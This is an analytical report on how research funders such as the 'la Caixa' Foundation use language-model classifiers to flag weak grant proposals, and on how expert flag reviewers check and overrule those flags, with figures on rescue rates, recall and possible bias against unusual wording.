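# Human review of proposals flagged by an automated screening model: how experts can overrule the model

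## What automated screening does and why people check it

Research funders and innovation prizes choose a few projects from a large pool of applications. Most rely on peer review, in which specialists read and score each proposal. Some funders now first use a flagging model, a computer program that reads every application and marks those it predicts are unlikely to succeed, so that specialists need not spend time on them. These predictions are sometimes wrong, so a careful funder has experts look at the marked applications before rejecting any.

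An application to such a funder passes through up to six stages. In the format check, staff or simple software confirm that the application arrived on time with all its documents and that the applicant is eligible. The flagging model then estimates from the text how likely the proposal is to fail. If the estimate is high enough, the proposal gets a flag, a recommendation to remove it from the competition. Flag reviewers, experts in the field, read the flagged proposals and decide which to remove. All remaining proposals go to full peer review, where specialists score them in detail. The funder often interviews the top-scoring applicants before making its awards.

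The format check and the model's screening both end some applications early, but the model's flag is a prediction rather than a fact such as a missed deadline. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, argues that merit depends on the criteria a particular funder applies to a particular project, so a model cannot detect it as a property of the proposal itself. A flagging model estimates only how reviewers would have scored the text.

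### Why funders screen

Applications have grown much faster than funding. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, assessed 15,436 applications in 2017–18 and 30,550 in 2024–25 (UKRI, 2025). The number of awards rose by only 3 percent, to 5,667, so the award rate fell from 36 to 19 percent.

The steepest growth in applications is recent. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) collected figures from 12 funders in six countries. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to these funders rose 17 percent between 2022 and 2024, and 57 percent between 2022 and 2025. That implies a rise of about a third between 2024 and 2025. The three-year increase ranged from 14 percent, for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships, to 142 percent, for the European Union's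 Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

Rees and Wilsdon think AI explains a good part of this growth, though they concede nobody can yet say exactly how much. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, attributes the British growth partly to tight money, the closure of some schemes, and universities pressing staff harder to win the grants that remain. Still, applications have plainly become easier to write. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, an Australian researcher describes producing a nearly finished medical research application in two hours, with about twenty follow-up prompts and little intellectual input. AI agents can also gather material and submit the form on their own. Rees said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that with these agents "the marginal cost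 of producing an application falls to zero".

The number of reviewers has not grown in the same way. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025) reports that the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, whose biomedical programme uses a flagging model, receives more than 600 proposals for 25 to 33 awards and used to send each proposal to three experts. That was roughly 60 expert reviews per award. In Britain, UKRI (2026) acknowledges acute pressure on its reviewer colleges and is piloting a scheme in which applicants review one another's proposals.

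Funders can also cut the load by capping the number of applications per university, though Salmon notes that this moves the selection to institutions that may do it less well. They can also restrict AI in applications, as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did in July 2025 when it decided to refuse applications that AI has substantially developed. Rees and Wilsdon consider this kind of rule impossible to enforce.

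Screening out obviously weak proposals is harder to justify when there are fewer of them. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of applications fell below the quality threshold for further consideration in 2025, down from 20 percent in 2018. If the 2025 rate held for a funder whose model flagged a fifth of proposals, at least three-quarters of the flagged proposals would be above the threshold. The drop may partly reflect better prose rather than better ideas, since Technopolis Group warns that both human reviewers and language models can mistake fluent writing for good research.

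### The basic terms, with 100 invented proposals

A sound proposal is one that deserves full peer review, whether or not it is eventually funded. A flag on a sound proposal is a wrong flag. Flag reviewers can confirm a flag, which eliminates the proposal, or overrule it, which rescues the proposal and sends it to full peer review like any other.

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 60 are sound and 40 weak, and its model flags 30.

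| What happens to the proposal | Sound | Weak | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flag, goes to full peer review | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Flag, then rescue | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Flag, then confirmation and removal | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| All proposals | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Six of the 30 flags are wrong. The flag reviewers catch four of those six and also let three weak proposals through, so they send on seven of the 30 flagged proposals. This share, 23 percent, is the rescue rate.

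Recall is the share of sound proposals that stay in the competition. The model alone would keep 54 of the 60 sound proposals, or 90 percent. The flag reviewers raise that to 58, or about 97 percent.

Checking flags by hand reduces the time that screening saves. If full peer review takes three experts per proposal, removing all 30 flagged proposals would save 90 reviews, while removing only 23 saves 69. Having two flag reviewers read each flagged proposal also adds 60 readings. The arrangement is worthwhile only if checking a flag takes much less time than writing a full review.

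A real funder sees only the right-hand column of the table. It knows that it removed 23 proposals, but not that two of them were sound. It can therefore calculate the rescue rate easily, but estimating recall takes extra work.

### Two errors with different costs

A screening model can miss a weak proposal or flag a sound one. A few specialists will spend some hours reviewing the weak proposal and will probably reject it. But if the funder removes a sound proposal, later reviewers normally never see it, so they can't correct the mistake.

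Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a screening model. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues tested two automated methods on 959 proposals to an Indian national programme. A committee had already chosen 323 of them for peer review. One method matched the text against keyword lists that people had compiled for the programme's priorities. The other asked a large language model whether the proposal's objectives fitted the call.

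| Result against the committee's choices | Keyword method | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 80.9% | 71.7% |
| Recall | 79.0% | 45.8% |
| Chosen proposals it would have removed | 68 | 175 |
| Rejected proposals it would have sent on | 115 | 96 |

The language model was 72 percent accurate, while a rule that rejected every proposal would have scored 66 percent. The model would have removed more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted. It did let fewer unwanted proposals through, but that is less valuable at this stage.

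Nagarajappa and colleagues tested a single set-up, so their experiment does not show that keywords beat language models in general. Fixed exclusion rules made the language model's filter stricter, and the task was to judge fit with the call rather than scientific quality. Still, even the better method, used without a human check, would have shut out about one in five of the proposals that the committee chose.

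An applicant whose sound proposal is wrongly removed loses the specialists' assessment, even if the proposal would have been rejected later. That is often the case when only 19 percent of applications win an award, as at UKRI, because most sound proposals fail anyway. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that the funder also loses legitimacy. Wrong removals matter much more if they are not random, because losing the same kind of proposal every year changes what gets studied, while a few chance losses have little effect on the overall pattern of funding.

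A British case from 2026 shows why people need to check flagged proposals before they are removed. CRANE, a publicly funded network of cyber security researchers, offered about £580,000 for pilot projects. Its call for proposals (CRANE, 2026) said that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. An AI tool then rejected half of the proposals before any person had seen them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics protested, and within two weeks CRANE had committed to redoing the review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). Human control of the final ranking had not protected applicants whose proposals were rejected before that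 stage.

### No list of sound proposals exists

The number of sound proposals in the invented table is an assumption. A real funder has to use a stand-in for soundness, usually the scores or decisions of earlier peer reviewers. These are noisy, and funders also train flagging models on them.

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Yusuf measured how closely people agree when they rank grant applications, using 2,267 recent applications to two UKRI research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and physical sciences. The average correlation between two reviewers' rankings was 0.24, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Between two members of the funding panels, which meet later, it was 0.38.

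A correlation of 0.24 is low, since it means one reviewer's ranking accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in another's (0.24 squared). Averaging the scores of three such reviewers helps, but the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of an average shows that their mean would still correlate with the mean of three others at only about 0.49, or (3 × 0.24) / (1 + 2 × 0.24). Some proposals therefore scored poorly in the past only because of the reviewers they happened to get, and a model trained on those scores treats them as weak proposals.

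Yusuf also had six fairly small open-weight language models score the same applications. The best model's scores, averaged over ten runs, correlated at 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, not far below the reviewers' agreement with each other, but at only 0.14 with those of individual panel members. Yusuf concludes that such scores are too weak to replace experts at the panel stage but might help to find the weakest proposals early on. Similarly, in the studies that Technopolis Group cites, AI and human reviewers tend to agree about clearly strong and clearly weak proposals, but AI is worse at finer distinctions. This is the best argument for using a model only to find the weakest proposals.

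The noise also changes what an error rate means. The 79 percent recall that Nagarajappa and colleagues report measures agreement with one committee, and another committee would have picked a somewhat different 323. A flag reviewer's disagreement with the model does not prove the model wrong, since flag reviewers also disagree with one another. This uncertainty is a reason to be slow to remove a proposal on any single opinion, whether from a program or a person.

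### Which funders use what in 2026

Few funders use a model to flag proposals for removal. DORA, an initiative to reform how institutions assess research, brought together more than 40 representatives of funding organisations in March 2026. It reports that most of these funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, while several use it to match applications with assessors.

"la Caixa" is the main exception. Its system went live in 2023 after a pilot. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot, in which an algorithm detects immature proposals and suggests their removal to a human overseer. UKRI is moving more cautiously. In September 2026 it announced that it would test early triage by its own staff, including outright rejection, and would separately run AI on past applications to compare the results with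 human decisions. It has also opened data on up to 2,000 proposals to researchers who want to test generative AI in peer review, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*.

Matching reviewers to proposals is more common than screening them, and less contentious. The Swiss National Science Foundation compares the titles and abstracts of proposals with those of reviewers' publications. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook that RoRI produced with 13 funders, reports that the best method had 92 percent agreement with human choices in the life sciences but only 68 percent in the social sciences and humanities. Staff check every match, so a bad suggestion is easy to fix. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Use Artificial Intelligence to Analyze Government Grant Data*, the NIH does something similar with digital "fingerprints" of texts.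 Of the five case studies in the RoRI handbook, only "la Caixa" uses AI to remove proposals before review. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest that the old division of labour, in which staff handle administration and peers handle scientific content, may still mark the limit of legitimate AI use.

Other funders prohibit AI in assessment altogether. The European Research Council's reviewer guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), forbid reviewers to use AI to assess a proposal or to summarise it to save themselves reading, even if the AI runs on their own computer and no data leaves it. Reviewers may use AI to polish the language of a review or look up background on the topic. According to Technopolis Group, the Research Council of Finland bars both staff and reviewers from entering applications into generative AI tools, and does not use its own language-processing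 software in reviews or funding decisions.

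## How a model comes to flag sound proposals written in unusual language

A flagging model estimates a proposal's chances from how reviewers scored earlier texts. It can therefore flag a sound proposal just for its unusual language, meaning wording or structure unlike that of past successful proposals.

### From text to flag

*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that the "la Caixa" Foundation used in its 2023 call. The system combines three small language models, each of which processes the text of every proposal. Two, BioLinkBERT and BioELECTRA, had already learned the vocabulary of biomedicine from published papers. The third is another copy of BioLinkBERT with an adapter, a small set of extra layers that developers can train without changing the rest of the model.

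The developers trained each model on the full texts of proposals from earlier calls, together with their peer review scores, which run from 1 to 8. They left out personal and organisational data. They divided the old proposals into a bottom class with scores below 5.54, an intermediate class from 5.54 to 6.19 and a top class above 6.19. Training then adjusted each model to sort the old texts into these classes as accurately as possible. The foundation plans to retrain the models every year with the latest call added, which may shift the class boundaries slightly.

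For a new proposal, each model calculates a probability for each of the three classes, such as 50 percent for the bottom class, 30 percent for the intermediate class and 20 percent for the top class. The model then picks a class. The proposal gets a flag only if all three models pick the bottom class. Otherwise, it goes to full peer review.

This procedure involves two cut-offs, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give only one, the score of 5.54 that defines a weak proposal in the training data. The other is the probability at which a model assigns a proposal to the bottom class. Classifiers usually pick the most likely class, which can have a probability of only 34 percent when there are three classes. A model could therefore vote to remove a proposal while giving it a 66 percent probability of belonging in a higher class.

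One reviewer's score can also change which side of the cut-off a proposal falls on. Suppose three reviewers give a proposal 6, 6 and 5. The average is 5.67, which puts it in the intermediate class. If one of them had given a 5 instead of a 6, the average would be 5.33, and the proposal would enter the training data as a weak one.

The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for participation CaixaResearch Health Call 2025* give applicants a simpler description, of a single AI model, trained on previous editions, that flags applications "as not reaching the standards of the Call". They also say that it detects proposals with a very low probability of selection, which is different. The programme funded 6.7 percent of applications in the latest edition that Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cover, so most sound proposals also have a low probability of selection. The models also rely only on the scores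 of earlier texts and apply no standard.

### Three models that mostly agree

The foundation requires all three models to agree in order to reduce unfair rejections. How much protection this gives depends on whether the models make different mistakes. In 2022 the foundation ran them alongside its ordinary review process, without acting on the results. The published totals imply this breakdown of the 546 proposals:

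| Models that flagged the proposal | Proposals |
| --- | --- |
| None | 330 |
| One | 56 |
| Two | 44 |
| All three | 116 |

The three models cast 492 votes for removal (56 + 2 × 44 + 3 × 116), an average of 164 per model, or 30 percent of the proposals. If the votes were unrelated, all three models would vote to remove about 3 percent of the proposals (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), or 15. All three actually voted to remove 116, or 21 percent.

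Some of this agreement is welcome, because three good models should all flag a weak proposal. The totals don't distinguish this from shared mistakes, but they show that the unanimity rule has a modest effect, cutting flags from about 164 to 116, or by 29 percent.

Suppose each of the three models wrongly flags 10 of every 100 sound proposals. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would wrongly flag the same proposal only once in every 1,000 sound proposals. If the models shared wrong flags as often as they share flags in general, requiring all three to agree would only reduce the 10 to about 7. The true figure is probably in between, since the models should agree more often about weak proposals than about sound ones.

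The three models are likely to make the same mistakes because they all learned from the same proposals and scores, and two of them are versions of one program. Wording that is rare in past calls is equally rare in the training data of all three.

Methods that are less similar agree less often. In the Indian experiment on 959 proposals, Nagarajappa and colleagues found that the keyword method and the language model made the same decision on 645, or 67 percent. Much of this agreement is coincidence, because both methods rejected most proposals. The correlation between their decisions is about 0.27, compared with an average of about 0.71 between pairs of "la Caixa" models, assuming those models flag at similar rates. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that using three closely related models adds little to using one.

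A funder could instead require two different kinds of method to agree before flagging a proposal. In the Indian data, that rule would have flagged 495 proposals, compared with 589 for keywords alone. Anywhere from 0 to 68 of those 495 could have been proposals the committee chose, because the published totals don't show how much the two methods' mistakes overlapped.

Using models from different companies may not be enough. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had models from five developers score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The models' rankings correlated at 0.34 on average with one another, but at only 0.22 with the experts' rankings. Part of the gap may come from noise in the experts' scores, which lowers any correlation with them. Still, the models seem to respond to some of the same features of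 a text, which may not matter to experts.

### Why the model learns resemblance

The training data contain scores but no reasons for them. High-scoring proposals may have better controls and clearer hypotheses, but they may also share fashionable methods, stock phrases and a certain way of describing a work plan. Training keeps any pattern that helps predict the score, whether or not it is related to merit.

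Suppose that strong laboratories adopted a new sequencing technique a few years ago, and their proposals scored highly for other reasons. A model trained on proposals and scores from those years may then give a higher rating to any text that names the technique. An equally good proposal that uses an older technique, or a different name for the new one, would be rated lower.

After the 2022 trial, the foundation told its flag reviewers that the model applies no criteria of its own and only looks for statistical resemblance to earlier proposals whose scores are known. Sandström and Thelwall reached a similar conclusion about larger models. The best correlation they found, 0.33, came from a model given only the titles and summaries, and adding the main text brought no clear improvement for any model. They call the scores "pattern-based guesses" because a reviewer would need the main text to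 judge the methods.

Rare kinds of proposal are the most likely to be wrongly flagged, because the model has few examples of them. The "la Caixa" programme began in 2017 and receives 500 to 700 applications a year, so its models have learned from a few thousand texts at most. If only five of those texts came from, say, medical anthropology, and three happened to get harsh reviewers, the model could learn to associate that field's vocabulary with low scores.

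The models' predictions did match the programme's own decisions well. Only one of the 216 proposals that at least one model flagged in 2022 won funding in the ordinary process, whereas flagging at random would have included ten or more winners. But the reviewers who chose the winners came from the same system that had produced the training scores. The result shows that the models can predict this programme's preferences. If those preferences undervalue some kind of sound proposal, the models' predictions will reproduce that bias, and comparing them with the programme's own decisions won't reveal it.

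Retraining can make the problem worse. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect future training data to include proposals removed at the screening stage, labelled as bottom-group examples even though they never received a peer review score. If the flag reviewers mistakenly confirmed the flag on a sound proposal, the next model learns to associate its wording with weakness. The researchers call human experts essential for curating these data, but an expert who missed a sound proposal once may well miss it again.

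Applicants now also have less chance to correct a mistaken rejection. Under the 2025 rules, researchers whose proposals the foundation removed at this stage could apply again the next year. According to the "la Caixa" Foundation's *CaixaResearch Health Call* (2026), they can no longer lead a proposal in the following edition.

### Kinds of unusual language

Language can be unusual in several ways, and each could lead a model to flag a sound proposal for a different reason. The evidence on all of them is thin, consisting mostly of warnings, single cases and experiments on other kinds of model.

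The most familiar worry is that a model will penalize second-language English. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite earlier research warning that readability measures could disadvantage non-native speakers. "la Caixa" accepts applications only in English, from projects led by researchers in Spain and Portugal, so most of its applicants presumably write in a second language. The training texts must contain a lot of second-language English, so the risk falls on applicants whose English is weaker than their competitors'. Before the trial, the foundation checked its historical scores for human biases such as gender and geography and found no systematic ones. That is reassuring, but it does not show whether the models flag awkward prose more often.

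One experiment suggests that language models can overlook unclear writing instead of flagging it. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted flaws in six real computer science proposals and asked a language model to review them. Some flaws made the text less clear, such as vague methods, unexplained acronyms and missing connecting words. The reviews caught only about 6 percent of these clarity flaws, and never the acronyms or the missing connecting words. Thorne and colleagues think that language models fill such gaps from context.

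A general-purpose model that a funder simply asks for a review may therefore be quite tolerant of rough English. The "la Caixa" models, by contrast, learned from past scores, so if awkward sentences tended to appear in low-scoring proposals, the models could have learned that association.

Even a proposal in perfect English may be flagged if it uses vocabulary from another discipline. An engineer might describe an implant in terms of control loops and failure modes, where a clinician would write about regulation and complications. BioLinkBERT and BioELECTRA were trained on biomedical papers, where the engineer's terms are less common. In this programme, such proposals probably cluster in the enabling technologies area.

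Nobody seems to have compared flag rates for sound proposals written in unusual and conventional language. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, found that the best model's scores correlated slightly less with individual reviewers' scores in two social science calls (0.17 and 0.18) than in two engineering and physical science calls (both 0.20). But the social science reviewers also agreed less with each other, so the difference may have nothing to do with vocabulary.

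The mechanism is easier to see with keywords. People compiled the Indian keyword lists by hand to separate policy-oriented from technology-oriented research. A policy proposal that used none of the listed words would fail, however relevant it was. Nagarajappa and colleagues do not analyse the wording of the 68 committee choices that the keywords missed, so it is unclear how many failed for this reason.

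The evidence about new topics comes from the foundation that runs the system, which warned its flag reviewers that the models may flag proposals that are too special or innovative compared with previous projects, even if they are not of poor quality. Thelwall and colleagues similarly suggest that human experts may be more open than language models in general to an emerging problem such as a new virus. Neither source includes a count of such cases.

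*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of US federal research grants, measures how far each abstract is in meaning from those the same agency funded the year before. A funder could calculate this distance for its own applications and check whether it is greater for flagged proposals than for unflagged ones with similar peer review scores.

One documented case suggests that local or applied framing can lead the models to flag a sound proposal. The flagged proposal that won funding in 2022 described its project very differently from proposals that usually succeed in the call. Reviewers in the ordinary process had also given it mixed reports, because some thought its impact was too local. The models may have learned this reaction from earlier reviewers. The project was funded after the interview stage, where applicants could answer such doubts in person.

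A second winner in 2022 was just as unlike the usual projects, but no model flagged it. So an unusual description does not always lead to a flag, and two cases are far too few to estimate how often it does.

The last kind is unconventional structure. The "la Caixa" application form limits this because all applicants fill in the same sections, from the state of the art to a contingency plan. But they can also upload up to three pages of figures, and the model analyses only text fields, so it misses any argument that depends on a diagram. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues stress that proposals must keep a similar structure from year to year, or the model will learn from obsolete criteria. The approach did not transfer to the foundation's innovation programme, which had too little data and where proposal structure and evaluation criteria varied. This suggests that structure matters to the method,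 but it doesn't show how many oddly organised proposals the model would flag.

### Would a general-purpose language model do better?

A funder that starts today might skip the training and simply ask a large language model to assess each proposal against the call. Such a model would not copy the preferences of one programme's past reviewers so directly. Four tests from 2026 show how well this works:

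| Test | Proposals | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nagarajappa and colleagues | 959 from an Indian programme, objectives only | Language model kept 45.82% of the committee's choices, keywords kept 78.95% |
| Thelwall and colleagues | 2,267 from Britain, two sections of each | Best model correlated at 0.26 with average reviewer scores |
| Sandström and Thelwall | 142 from Sweden, dating from 1994 | Models correlated at 0.22 on average with expert scores, the best at 0.33 |
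| Thorne and colleagues | Six from Britain, with planted flaws | Reviews identified 21% of the flaws |

The Indian result looks the worst but is the hardest to interpret. Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the language model or, as Thelwall and colleagues point out, explain their methods in detail. The keyword method had the advantage of lists made for this call. The fixed exclusion rules could also reject a proposal that mentioned an excluded subject only in passing, so some of the 175 missed proposals may be due to the rules rather than the model, and the experiment is best read as a warning about strict filters.

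The British and Swedish correlations are more informative about ranking. From the British correlation, Thelwall and colleagues estimate that the best model would pick the better of two proposals 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss, if the reviewers' average scores are right.

For screening, the proposals that the model scores lowest matter most. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 means that about a third of the proposals in the model's lowest fifth would be in the top half of the reviewers' ranking. Not all of these would be real mistakes, because the reviewers' averages are also unreliable. Even so, flags based on such scores would need careful checking.

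The models' scores also fall within a narrow range. In the largest of the four British calls, with 752 applications, reviewers gave an average of 4.09 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.83. The best model gave an average of 4.86, with a standard deviation of only 0.25. A cut-off that makes sense for human scores would therefore flag almost nothing, and the funder would have to flag the lowest-ranked proposals instead. But only about 0.2 points separate an average proposal from the lowest fifth. Each score is the mean of ten runs, so an average proposal could fall into the lowest fifth if just two runs came out one point lower.

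Thorne and colleagues measured this instability. When they had a model score whole proposals repeatedly, only 14 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between versions of a proposal. The rest was mostly noise from one run to the next. Having the model review each group of sections separately raised the figure to 50 percent. When the model instead played five reviewers with different priorities and then combined their views, the figure was only 11 percent, and it found no more flaws than a single review did.

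All the models named in these tests are small or medium-sized, and much stronger ones now exist. Funders may not be able to use them, however, because applications are confidential. UKRI allowed Thelwall and colleagues to run only offline models in a secure environment. The models tested in Britain also received only two sections of each application, which probably lowered their scores. The tests therefore show what a cautious funder could do in 2026, not the most that language models can achieve.

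### When most applicants use AI to polish their prose

Whether a proposal's language is unusual depends on how everyone else writes, and that is changing. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) notes earlier findings that words and phrases typical of language models have become more common in journal abstracts and peer reviews since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Grant applicants have the same tools, so the language of proposals may be changing too.

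Scores for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships are the clearest sign that applications have changed. Bulla and Mikula, in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that these scores have become compressed near the top of the scale. According to a European Commission table, 4.87 percent of proposals fell below the quality threshold of 70 points, whereas about 20 percent used to. More than 92 percent scored at least 74. Some proposals that scored 97 out of 100 got no money, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*.

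Bulla and Mikula think that AI has separated the form of a proposal from its scientific substance, so that good writing no longer indicates good research. The timing fits only loosely, because Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, notes that the distribution of scores was very steady from 2018 to 2024 and jumped in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out. Perhaps most applicants started using AI tools late, or the tools only then became good enough. The applicant pool also changed, growing from 10,360 to about 17,000 in a single year. But a rush of new applicants would more naturally lower the average quality than raise it, so AI remains the most likely explanation.

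Whether other applicants' use of AI to polish their prose makes a model more likely to flag unpolished human writing depends on how the model sets its flags. If a funder flags the lowest-ranked fifth of proposals, an applicant who writes without AI can drop into that fifth because the others have improved their prose. The "la Caixa" models classify each proposal separately, so other applicants' polish makes no difference until the models are retrained.

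Whether a retrained model flags sound proposals written in unusual language depends on the reviewers. If they give polished proposals higher scores, the model will learn to treat rough prose as a sign of weakness. If nearly everyone polishes their proposals and reviewers stop being impressed, polish will no longer predict the score, and the model may come to ignore it. The model would then have only a handful of unpolished proposals to learn from, so it could only guess about them.

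Compressed scores would also make the training data less reliable. When most proposals score within a few points of each other, whether a proposal falls in the bottom class depends more on which reviewers it got.

AI editing would also change which applicants are affected. It removes much of the disadvantage of writing in a second language for those who use it, so the new outliers would be applicants who avoid AI on principle or because a funder restricts it. This is inferred from how the models work, and no published test has yet measured the effect. A funder could test it cheaply by having a language model polish the wording of proposals that scored well before 2022, without changing their content, and comparing the flags on the two versions.

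## Two review layers in use and their results

Two organisations have published results from a screening process in which people can correct the model. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, experts read every flagged proposal before the Foundation can remove it. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose, uses its model to pass or fail clear cases without staff review and sends only the doubtful ones to staff.

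### How "la Caixa" checks a flag

The Foundation sends each proposal that all three of its models flag to two reviewers. Both have sat on the programme's earlier selection committees, so they know what kind of project usually wins. According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, the reviewers must decide whether there is reasonable doubt about the flag. If either has such a doubt, the proposal goes to full peer review, so it can be removed only if both uphold the flag.

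The check is designed to be brief. For the call that closed on 18 November 2026, the "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) schedules format and content checks for the rest of November and December, and full peer review for January to April. Three or four experts score each proposal in full peer review, whereas a flag reviewer only decides whether a proposal should go to peer review.

Former committee members can quickly tell whether a flagged proposal resembles past winners, but the models already measure that resemblance. A reviewer who relies on a sense of what usually wins therefore does little to protect a sound proposal that is unlike anything the programme has funded.

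### One trial and four live rounds

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give full figures for the 2022 trial and the first live round in 2023. For 2025, Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* (2025) reports the numbers of flags and rescues, and its count of removals matches the one in the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025). The foundation's *Results of the Call* (2024) and (2026) give only the number of removals.

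| Call | Proposals | Flags | Rescues | Removals | Rescue rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 36% |
| 2024 | 580 | not published | not published | 41 | unknown |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 38% |
| 2026 | 800 | not published | not published | 78 | unknown |

In the two live rounds with complete figures, the flag reviewers overruled more than a third of the flags, so they were not just approving the model's list. The rescue rate was lower in the trial. After the trial, the Foundation stressed to reviewers that wrongly confirming a flag is a worse mistake than wrongly rescuing a proposal. This may have made them more willing to rescue proposals, although some of the difference could be chance.

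Only 7 percent of proposals were removed in 2024, possibly because the models flagged fewer proposals that year or because the reviewers overruled more of the flags. In 2026 one further applicant withdrew after a flag. The Foundation gives no reason, but the applicant may have hoped to avoid its ban on leaders of removed proposals leading a bid in the next edition.

### What the 2022 trial found

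A rescue rate measures how often reviewers disagree with the model, but not whether they disagree about the right proposals. The trial is the best evidence on that question because every proposal went through full peer review, regardless of the models' flags and the flag reviewers' decisions.

The flag reviewers read more proposals than they would in a live round. They received all 216 that at least one model had flagged and 13 that no model had flagged, and they knew that some unflagged proposals were included. After making its awards, the Foundation compared the reviewers' decisions with the results.

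Two proposals for unusual projects had won funding, although both flag reviewers would have discarded them. All three models had flagged one of these proposals, and the other was among the 13 without a flag. None of the 30 rescued proposals reached the interviews.

In a live round, the proposal without a flag would have been safe, because flag reviewers would never have seen it. It still tells us something about them. They may have assumed that the models had flagged it, as they had most of the pile, and gone along with that. Or they may have disliked the proposal for their own reasons, in which case experts can miss unusual projects without any help from a model. One case can't separate these explanations, but hiding the flags would only help with the first. (Whether to hide them is disputed, and the Foundation decided against it.)

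It is unclear which proposals the 30 rescues came from. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues write that the reviewers received all 229 proposals and rescued 30, which would be 13 percent. But in their diagram, the 30 come from the 116 proposals that all three models flagged, which gives the 26 percent in the table. Newman-Griffis and colleagues support the diagram, since they report that one of 86 rejected proposals won funding, and 86 is 116 minus 30. If the diagram is right, the reviewers' decisions on the other 113 proposals remain unpublished, apart from the one winner they missed. Those decisions would show how often experts want to discard proposals that the models would let through.

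The only measured error rate for models and reviewers together is one winner lost in 86 removals. The Foundation has removed 258 proposals since 2023, so at the same rate it would have lost three winners. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single case, and the true number could be anywhere from almost none to more than a dozen. The number of sound proposals lost is probably larger, since most sound proposals don't win.

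Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz of the Foundation told Nature that it removes proposals that "have no chance of being finally selected", but the trial shows that this is a slight overstatement. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe each removal as a "win" for the system because nobody has to do any more work on a proposal after a flag and two confirmations. Counting removals is a fair way to measure the effort saved, but the count would be the same if some of the removed proposals were excellent.

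### What happened to the rescued proposals

In 2023, one of the 35 rescued proposals reached the interviews, and it was not funded. The programme invites around 80 proposals to interview, nearly one in five of the 430 that went to full peer review that year. If the rescued proposals had been typical of that group, six or seven of them would have reached the interviews. Proposals flagged by only one or two models went straight to full peer review in 2023. Only one of these reached the interviews, and it was not funded either.

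The flags therefore helped predict how proposals would fare, even when experts disagreed with the flags. The simplest explanation is that the flag reviewers gave many weak proposals the benefit of the doubt, as the Foundation had asked them to. But peer reviewers may also mark down unusual proposals, just as the earlier reviewers did whose scores were used to train the models. In that case, some rescued proposals were better than their results suggest.

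Rescuing a proposal can also be the right decision even if the proposal is not funded, so the peer review scores of rescued proposals would be more informative than their funding results. The programme's cut-off for its bottom class in 2023 was 5.54, and a rescued proposal that scored above this was not weak by that standard. The Foundation has not published these scores.

### Which proposals the Foundation removes

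The Foundation's results pages list proposals by field and by the project leader's gender, before and after screening. Every proposal passed the format check in 2025 and 2026, so the difference between the two counts is the number of proposals removed from each group, except that the 2026 difference also includes one withdrawal.

| Group, 2025 and 2026 together | Proposals | Removals | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
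| Led by women | 667 | 77 | 11.5% |
| Led by men | 837 | 75 | 9.0% |
| Enabling technologies | 325 | 31 | 9.5% |
| The four disease areas | 1,189 | 124 | 10.4% |

Proposals in enabling technologies, where unusual vocabulary is most likely, are not removed more often than others, which is mildly reassuring. The models may flag these proposals no more often than others, or they may flag them more often and the flag reviewers overrule the extra flags. The Foundation does not publish the breakdown of flags needed to determine which is true.

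Across both years combined, women's proposals had a higher removal rate. This is weak evidence of bias, because a gap of this size would turn up by chance about one time in ten and the difference went the other way in 2024. The gap is still worth watching, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest checking whether the models flag a disproportionate number of proposals led by women.

### How much work the layer saves

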